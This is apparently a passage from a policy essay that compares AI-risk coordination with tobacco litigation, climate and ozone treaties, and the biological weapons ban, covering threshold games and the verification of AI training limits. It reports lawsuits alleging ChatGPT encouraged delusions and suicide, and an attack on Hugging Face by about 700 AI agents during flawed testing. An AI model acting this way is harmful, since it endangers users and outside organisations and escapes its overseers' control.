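That reason is weaker than it sounds, because AI developers would bear only a tiny part of the loss. If a catastrophe killed eight billion people, a developer's 8,000 employees would account for one death in a million. Its leaders might accept a 1% risk to their own lives for wealth or new medicines. Mountaineers accept roughly that risk to climb Everest, but an AI developer would impose it on everyone else. The shared danger also gives developers no reason to prevent smaller harms that leave their own staff unhurt, such as a cyberattack on another company.

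#### Harm that people can count

Researchers could count deaths from lung cancer and compare smokers with non-smokers, but the tobacco companies still delayed action for decades by demanding more proof. Nobody can gather that kind of evidence about an AI catastrophe, so opponents of AI regulation will probably find it easier to delay action. They also don't need to invent doubt, because experts already disagree about the danger.

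For the same reason, an AI company that keeps developing AI is less clearly at fault than a company that keeps selling a product its own scientists have linked to cancer. But some harms from AI can already be counted, including loss-of-control incidents and injuries to users. Courts are now considering these harms.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The first state to sue the tobacco industry did so 44 years after the 1950 studies. A week after Florida's suit, Stan noted in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) that courts had refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have from liability for what their users post.

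On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI failed to act adequately on warnings from whistleblowers. Like the tobacco cases, these claims concern the difference between what a company knew and what it told customers.

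OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In three private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it has argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the second argument, claims that ChatGPT is a defective product would fail, but the states could still argue that OpenAI misled the public.

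California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state claims that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, Xinhua reports. It says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it takes the problem seriously and will continue to work with the attorney general. It had already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

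The penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them as a separate violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

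The evidence that lawsuits uncover may matter more than the money they win. The tobacco suits forced companies to hand over the documents that showed what they knew. California complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so outsiders could learn much more about how the company handles risk if a court ordered it to produce internal records.

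In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The tobacco settlement did not include such restrictions. They could prevent harm, whereas damages are paid only after harm occurs.

State lawsuits can still win large concessions from technology companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The protections didn't bind Meta's competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

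The tobacco settlement dealt with this problem better. The four companies that signed it sold nearly all the cigarettes in the United States. States also passed laws requiring manufacturers that stayed out to set money aside for future claims, so they couldn't easily undercut the others. An order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic, Google and foreign developers free to carry on. OpenAI's call for industry-wide rules is self-serving, but the tobacco settlement shows why states might want them too.

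## Greenhouse gas emissions: a shared and delayed harm

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays for the cuts itself, but everyone on Earth shares the benefit, and many of the people who will benefit most haven't been born yet. Emissions are therefore a standard example of a collective action problem, and a test of whether many actors will accept costs now to prevent a harm that is shared, delayed and uncertain.

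### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

Oil companies, like tobacco companies, had good evidence of the harm early on. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), compared the company's forecasts with the warming that followed. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 projections made between 1977 and 2003. Ten of the 16 agreed with later temperatures, within the margin of error. Twelve agreed after the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels.

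The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of university and government scientists. Supran and colleagues gave them an average skill score of 67%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Publicly, however, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still stressed doubts about the main causes of climate change in 2013. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the old projections against the temperature record.

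The company's doubts probably slowed action, but they can't explain all of the delay. Governments had equally good forecasts from their own scientists. In 1992, more than 150 governments signed a UN convention that aims to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Many governments that accepted the science still let their emissions grow.

### Emissions since 1990

In 1990 the world emitted about 22.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about two-thirds more. The comparison is approximate because only the 2026 figure subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement slowly reabsorbs.

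The projected 0.4% fall in fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 is weak evidence of restraint. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports, and the main cause is the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) shows similar dips after the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the covid pandemic. Emissions rose again after each dip. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, are still heading for a record in 2026.

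Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement and promised to keep warming well below 2°C while aiming for 1.5°C. At that time, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected existing policies to lead to 3–3.5°C by 2100. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the figure to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C a year earlier, though part of the drop came from a new method. The 2026 figure is again 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). If countries fulfil their pledges, UNEP now expects 2.6°C, up from the 2.3–2.5°C it expected in 2025. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) separately estimates 2.7°C under current policies and says climate action has stalled for five years.

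UNEP's latest report, published in October 2026, concludes that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. The best remaining option is to limit the peak to 1.7–1.8°C and bring temperatures back down by 2100. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the executive summary, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their new pledges would cut them by only 11–15%.

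#### Where emissions are falling

Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while still growing, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 produce about a quarter of the world's fossil emissions. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Emissions from power stations fell slightly that year.

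Much of this progress came from making restraint cheaper. In the 2000s, when solar power was very expensive, Germany paid generous prices for it. The demand helped manufacturers, especially in China, expand and cut their costs, and by the 2020s solar was often the cheapest source of new electricity. A country that builds solar farms because they're the cheapest option isn't giving anything up. But Germany's early subsidies were a sacrifice, and they helped everyone without a global treaty.

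### Why the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy upper-atmosphere ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use of the main CFCs by half, and they later strengthened the treaty to phase them out. Every UN member state has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. In a 2022 UN assessment, scientists projected that the ozone over Antarctica would recover by about 2066.

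CFCs did global harm, like greenhouse gases, and the harm was slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. But the Montreal Protocol had several advantages that climate agreements lack. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could achieve most of the treaty's goal by regulating a small industry.

Those companies could also sell substitutes. DuPont had looked for them in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed in 1986, as a treaty became more likely, so the substitutes existed partly because of pressure to restrict CFCs. Some of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries amended the treaty to cut those too.

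DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The tobacco companies made similar promises, but DuPont eventually kept its word. In early March 1988 it was still refusing to stop. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would phase out production. By then the treaty required large cuts, CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company hoped to sell the replacements.

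Acting alone was also worthwhile for some countries. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the planned cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits to Americans at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these estimates, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

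Other countries had less to gain, and the treaty gave them further reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) explain how the trade restrictions discouraged free riding, in which a country enjoys other countries' restraint without contributing. A country that expected others to join did better to join too if it would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by free riding. The restrictions thus turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable.

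The Paris Agreement has no such mechanism. Each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. When the United States left in January 2026, the agreement imposed no trade restrictions on it.

### Games with an uncertain threshold

Fear of a catastrophe could in principle replace sanctions. If everyone knew that one more tonne of carbon dioxide would trigger a disaster, nobody would want to emit it, so no one would have to enforce a limit. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

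Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emissions cuts, and another €20 that they couldn't spend. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players 5 cents. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

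Each player received €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, but only €16 if nobody bought any. Players could announce a group target and pledge a number of chips, but their pledges weren't binding.

Ten groups played this version, and ten played each of three others. In one, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. The last version had both uncertainties. A computerised wheel picked the unknown numbers after the players had bought their chips.

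When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster, including all ten that didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided disaster, and 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

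This is because uncertainty makes each chip less likely to be the one that prevents disaster. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have bought 149, one more chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from that, plus the usual 5 cents, but pays €1 for the chip. The ten players together gain €2, so they would all like someone to buy it, but no one has a selfish reason to.

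The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty is too much. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*R* + €0.05 to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if *R* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with narrower ranges:

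| Chips needed | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, while every group in the 140-to-160 version failed. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so only the three middle rows are new evidence.

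Students playing once for small sums are a rough model of governments, which negotiate for decades and can punish each other. The players were also equally rich and equally exposed to the loss, which probably made it easier for them to agree. They knew the odds for each possible threshold, which governments don't. In a related experiment, cooperation suffered most when players didn't know these odds, although groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

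#### An unknown threshold in AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, or whether the danger begins at a single point. The games suggest this uncertainty is a serious obstacle to restraint, even among developers who agree that the danger is real.

In the two-developer example, pressing on is the better choice, even against a rival who holds back, unless the risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 15. Suppose that one of the next 20 models will cause a catastrophe, that all 20 are equally likely to be the one, and that each brings the same gain as in the example. The developers could both stop if they knew it was the next model, but the chance of that is only 1 in 20, so they press on. If nothing goes wrong, the chances for the following four models are 1 in 19, 1 in 18, 1 in 17 and 1 in 16, still too low to stop them. By the time the risk reaches 1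 in 15, they have taken a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Real developers could do worse than this. They don't know that the danger lies within the next 20 models, so they may see five safe releases as evidence that there is no danger ahead.

Better tests of AI models would reduce the uncertainty, but probably not by enough. In the games, groups failed even when the threshold could only be between 140 and 160, within 7% of the average. Developers have trouble even defining such a threshold. Anthropic's capability thresholds, for example, are ambiguous. Governments have a similar problem with the 2°C limit, which they negotiated without knowing where the physical tipping points lie. A country that exceeds its share of emissions doesn't trigger an immediate disaster, so the limit isn't self-enforcing.

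Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should look for other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. Besides trade restrictions, they suggest technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them, which is how an international treaty reduced oil pollution from tankers. If several large markets required the same safety features in AI models, a developer might build them into every model rather than maintain a separate version for each country. That would work for measures such as testing and security, but it wouldn't lead anyone to stop development.

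### Whether AI is more like carbon or ozone

In the number of actors involved, AI resembles ozone depletion more than climate change. Four emitters (China, the United States, India and the European Union) produce about 59% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, so climate negotiations also depend heavily on a few governments. But those governments have to change the behaviour of millions of drivers, farmers and factory owners. Frontier AI has few developers and even fewer chip suppliers, at least until better algorithms make it cheaper to build.

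The export controls that Miotti proposes for countries outside a superintelligence treaty resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members. But no government expected CFCs to give it military dominance. A government that expects this from superintelligence might accept a severe loss of trade, and China is developing its own chips.

AI has no substitute as convenient as the replacements for CFCs. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, but a narrow AI tool can't do everything that a general AI agent can. AI is more like fossil fuels in the 1990s, when clean energy existed but was expensive or inconvenient for most uses. The history of solar power suggests that governments could help by paying for research into safer designs before they are competitive, but that this might take decades. A safer design would also have to stay competitive while the dangerous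 ones kept improving, whereas solar power competed with coal plants that were improving slowly.

For most AI developers, abstaining would be more like giving up fossil fuels than giving up CFCs, and for some it would be worse. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from AI, so stopping would threaten their survival, as giving up oil would threaten ExxonMobil's. Google has other businesses, but it fears losing them to rivals with better AI. For countries, the difference from CFCs is even greater. American officials could compare the $21 billion cost of giving up CFCs with a far larger benefit from fewer cancer deaths. AI has no comparable estimate that most experts accept, because they disagree about both the probability of a catastrophe and the value of the technology. If governments became convinced the risk was high, abstaining could look as sensible as giving up CFCs did.

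AI may cause harm sooner than carbon dioxide or CFCs do. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries and CFCs destroy ozone for decades, so today's decision-makers escape much of the damage. A dangerous AI model could do harm within months or days of its release. The shorter delay gives developers a stronger selfish reason to be careful, but it may leave them much less time to correct a mistake. The success of the ozone treaty shows that a long delay doesn't rule out restraint if the other conditions are good.

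Restraint by one actor helps predictably with both gases. A country that avoids emitting a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide reduces warming by roughly the same amount whether others emit a lot or a little, although some of its factories may move abroad and emit there. With AI, as in Conitzer's example of the flammable house, the benefit depends on whether the risks add up. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them stops, the total risk falls from about 9.6% to about 7.8%, a reduction of nearly a fifth, much as with carbon. But if all five use similar methods and their models share the same hidden flaw, the total risk stays at 2% until all five stop.

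## Biological weapons: a ban that is hard to check

Breaking a ban on biological weapons is much easier to hide than breaking a promise to cut emissions. A site that makes the weapons can look like one that makes vaccines, whereas outsiders can count a country's power stations and estimate how much fuel it burns. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has never had inspectors, so its history helps show whether a ban can hold when cheating is hard to see.

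### Why the United States gave up its weapons

The United States had run an offensive biological weapons programme since 1943. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up these weapons and limit its research to defence. He didn't wait for a treaty or ask the Soviet Union for anything in return. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stockpile.

Nixon said the weapons could have massive, unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable consequences. Military planners couldn't rely on them, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weaker countries most, so the United States had little reason to show the world how to build one. Public opinion mattered too. Critics of the Vietnam War had attacked the American use of tear gas and herbicides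 there, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas.

One rival really did disarm first, then, but it gave up something its leaders thought they could do without.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may still keep dangerous organisms for medical or defensive work, so whether a project is legal can depend on its purpose, which outsiders can't see. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including the United States and Russia, can veto an investigation.

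The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. American officials doubted that inspections would catch a determined cheat, and since the United States had already given up its biological weapons, they thought a treaty without inspections was better than none.

The Soviet government joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat to hide much of the work inside an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines for civilians. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, more than any other country's ever had.

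In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but it couldn't prove this. In 1988 Soviet doctors were still defending the meat explanation to American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, who found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

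Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from two of its senior scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured US sites in December 1991 and saw no sign of an offensive programme. This is one man's account, but it suggests that inspections, besides catching cheats, can reassure people who would otherwise cheat because they think their rival does.

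Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

#### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add the missing checks. The protocol would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats but would put defence and trade secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier, but the negotiations collapsed.

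Members set up a working group in 2022 to look for ways to strengthen the treaty, and the group was still meeting in December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group that the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). But he said it still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow scientific developments.

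In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that such a system might look for signs of unusual genetic engineering. It would still need data from countries that may not want to share them. In a special report from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, Bertherat and colleagues argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to discourage a biological arms race.

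Governments still accuse each other of breaking the ban. In 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and it raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies the charge and has accused the United States of doing military biological work in Ukraine. In 2022 the Security Council voted down a Russian request to investigate that accusation. The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged attack, but no international body can inspect a suspected programme to settle these disputes.

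### How well the ban has worked

The Soviet programme was a severe failure for the treaty. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, broke it on a huge scale for almost two decades, and an accident and defectors did more to expose the cheating than the treaty did. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, also built biological weapons in the 1980s, and South Africa's apartheid government ran a smaller secret programme.

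But more than 185 countries have joined the treaty, and most have no known programme. Armies have also rarely used biological weapons in war since 1945. Japan used them in China before then, and investigators suspect Rhodesian forces of using them in the 1970s.

The small number of known programmes is harder to interpret than the lack of attacks, because successfully hidden programmes would not be counted. If 30 countries had secretly run programmes for 20 years, each with a 5% chance of exposure in any year, outsiders would probably have discovered about 19 of them. They have confirmed only a few since 1975, which suggests that cheating was rare. But if the yearly chance was 1%, they would have discovered only five or six, and the record would be much weaker evidence of compliance.

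#### A weapon of little military use

The ban may have mostly held because few governments wanted the weapons. This explanation fits Nixon's decision well but fits the Soviet Union badly, because its government put enormous resources into biological weapons despite having thousands of nuclear ones. It also doesn't fully explain the restraint of countries without nuclear weapons, since by Meselson's argument they had the most to gain. Stigma and the fear that a rival would retaliate with biological weapons probably helped restrain those countries.

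The usefulness of a weapon also determines how good the checks need to be. In the first version of the two-developer example, each side gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both press on, and 5 if it presses on alone. Suppose two countries agree to a ban with these payoffs. If one catches the other cheating, it resumes its own programme, and both get 1. A country that cheats can expect 5 − 4*p*, where *p* is its chance of getting caught. This is less than the 3 it would get by complying if *p* is above 50%.

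If the payoff from undetected cheating is *T* instead of 5, the chance of detection must be above (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1):

| Payoff from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 21 | 90% |

The more valuable the banned thing is, the stronger the checks need to be, which is why a ban on a weapon of little use can survive weak ones. The checks also have to detect cheating before the cheater has secured the benefit. If a country is sure its rival is already cheating, it gets a payoff of 1 by cheating too and 0 by complying, so the risk of getting caught no longer deters it. Alibek thought the Soviet Union was in roughly this position.

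AI belongs near the bottom of the table. Companies, hospitals and armies all want it, so the biological weapons ban gives little reason to expect a general ban on AI to hold if compliance is only loosely checked. The precedent applies better to narrower limits. *AI and Arms Control* argues that a complete ban on military AI is infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but that states could prohibit particular applications, as they did with lasers designed to blind people permanently.

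A superintelligence that nobody could control would also be a poor weapon, because it could harm whoever used it, much as a disease can spread back to the attacker. But a government that thought it could keep control would not consider it a poor weapon.

### A comparison on eight dimensions

Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California, has compared AI more systematically with weapons that states have tried to control. The paper first appeared in December 2025. The revised version, Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives these ratings:

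| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, but with a large civilian industry | Mainly military, but with civilian power | Both motives present |
| Separating civilian from military work | Possible to a limited degree | Possible to a limited degree; outsiders can partly observe enrichment | Not possible |
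| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, but large-scale computing is partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed, since the weapons also bring prestige | Low, since leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and using models |
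| Time available | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Possibly less |

Dasdan concludes that AI is in a worse position for coordination than successful arms control was on most of the eight dimensions. In Dasdan's view, the most important barrier is that a country can't restrict military AI without also restricting the AI its economy uses. In the first version, Dasdan rated AI worse on all eight dimensions, called its development fundamentally unverifiable, and listed evidence that would refute the theory, such as a verified voluntary pause of at least a year that included major developers.

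The ratings are Dasdan's own qualitative judgements, not scores from a panel of experts, and Dasdan says that the comparison is not a measured ranking. The paper's computer-checked proofs cover only its game theory and the arithmetic of a separate index, so they don't support these ratings.

Counting dimensions also makes the case look stronger than it is. The first three ratings for AI aren't independent, because they all largely reflect the technology's usefulness to both armies and businesses. The comparison of time sets the observed history of past treaties against a guess about AI's future. Grouping chemical with biological weapons also hides the fact that biological weapons have no inspection regime. A biological weapons programme can fit in ordinary buildings, while frontier AI needs rare chips and enormous data centres, so AI could turn out to be easier to verify.

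### What outsiders can see of AI development

Data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. It cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. That number has probably grown, but inspectors could still visit them all, whereas they could never visit every laboratory capable of biological work.

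As a second check, inspectors could compare the number of advanced chips sold with the number they find in declared data centres, and investigate if any are missing. This is feasible because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Suppliers of cooling and other specialised equipment may also have records that point to an undeclared site.

A determined government could still hide a large project. It might power a secret data centre off the grid with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which generate up to a few hundred megawatts. It could also build underground, where outsiders may not be able to tell a data centre from other construction.

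Hiding an AI project will also get easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If that continues and algorithms keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a project that needs 130 megawatts today will need about 6 in two years. A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models every year unless its members kept lowering the limit.

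Counting chips doesn't show what researchers have learned. A better training method can fit in a short document, so inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has may still not know how capable its next model will be.

The Biological Weapons Convention permits or forbids similar work depending on its purpose, which is hard to check. The purpose of a computation is just as hard to check. Power use may help inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a model or running one for customers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But it wouldn't reveal whether the model in training was meant to discover drugs or plan cyberattacks, and a general model might do both. Developers can also use AI agents to do AI research, which might look from outside like serving ordinary customers.

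### Checking a slowdown by the United States and China

Most proposals for an agreement between the United States and China start with things inspectors can count. Each country would declare its large data centres, account for its advanced chips and stay below a limit on the computation used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using cameras to make sure nobody moves or tampers with the chips. Inspectors could also check the design of each building for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

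These methods work less well if a developer splits its training among many small sites. Whistleblower programmes could still help, because the people who organise the work would know about it. The Soviet case supports this, but it also shows that a secret can last, since Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat was created. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

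AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that fairly simple methods would be enough to verify a slowdown. Inspectors would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, search company records, question employees and examine the hardware. The article compares secretly training a model under these conditions to taking off from an airport without air traffic control noticing. That seems plausible at a declared site, but less convincing for a site the inspectors don't know about.

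Other researchers want technical checks that reveal less of a company's business. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each country could check. They discuss methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that some are more mature than others. Their team includes Chinese and Western researchers, which may help because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other side designed.

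The technical tools for verifying a pause in AI training are not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let countries switch the data centres back on for permitted work. An agreement would then be much less disruptive, because hospitals and businesses could keep using AI while dangerous training stopped.

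#### Lewis's case that agreements are unrealistic

In August 2026 James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, rejected calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls such agreements premature, and much of its argument applies to limits on AI in general.

The first problem Lewis sees is political. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into a generation of arms agreements, but the major powers have no comparable shared fear of AI. Lewis thinks that neither China nor Russia seems willing to discuss the risk seriously with the United States, and that China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. Russia, Europe and perhaps India would also want to take part in an agreement, and each added country would make it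 harder to reach.

Lewis also doubts that negotiators could find lasting limits or check compliance remotely without the other side's consent. Biological weapons have long posed this problem. People who earlier tried to control them even considered restricting breweries, because some brewing equipment can also be used in a weapons programme.

Events since August have weakened one part of the argument. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a September summit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since said that the talks have begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China is therefore willing to discuss the risks. But the summit produced no major breakthroughs,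 and an incident channel does not require either country to give up anything.

The Biological Weapons Convention is also a counterexample to the idea that a treaty needs a crisis first, since no biological disaster preceded it. But it supports Lewis in another way, because governments reached agreement partly by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated. Governments might sign an AI treaty without strong checks just as easily, and might be much more tempted to break it.

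Lewis's best objection may be that China could use negotiations to hold the United States back. Lewis writes that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A cap on training could work the same way if it was low enough to stop American developers but too high to affect Chinese ones. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China, in turn, won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle this dispute, because they can't establish whether the limits are fair, only whether each country is keeping to them.

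## War: rivals who fear each other

Two countries can agree on fair limits and let inspectors in, yet still come into conflict, even war, because one fears what the other will do later. War usually harms both sides, and governments that start one may risk their own survival, whereas tobacco executives risked mainly their customers' lives.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

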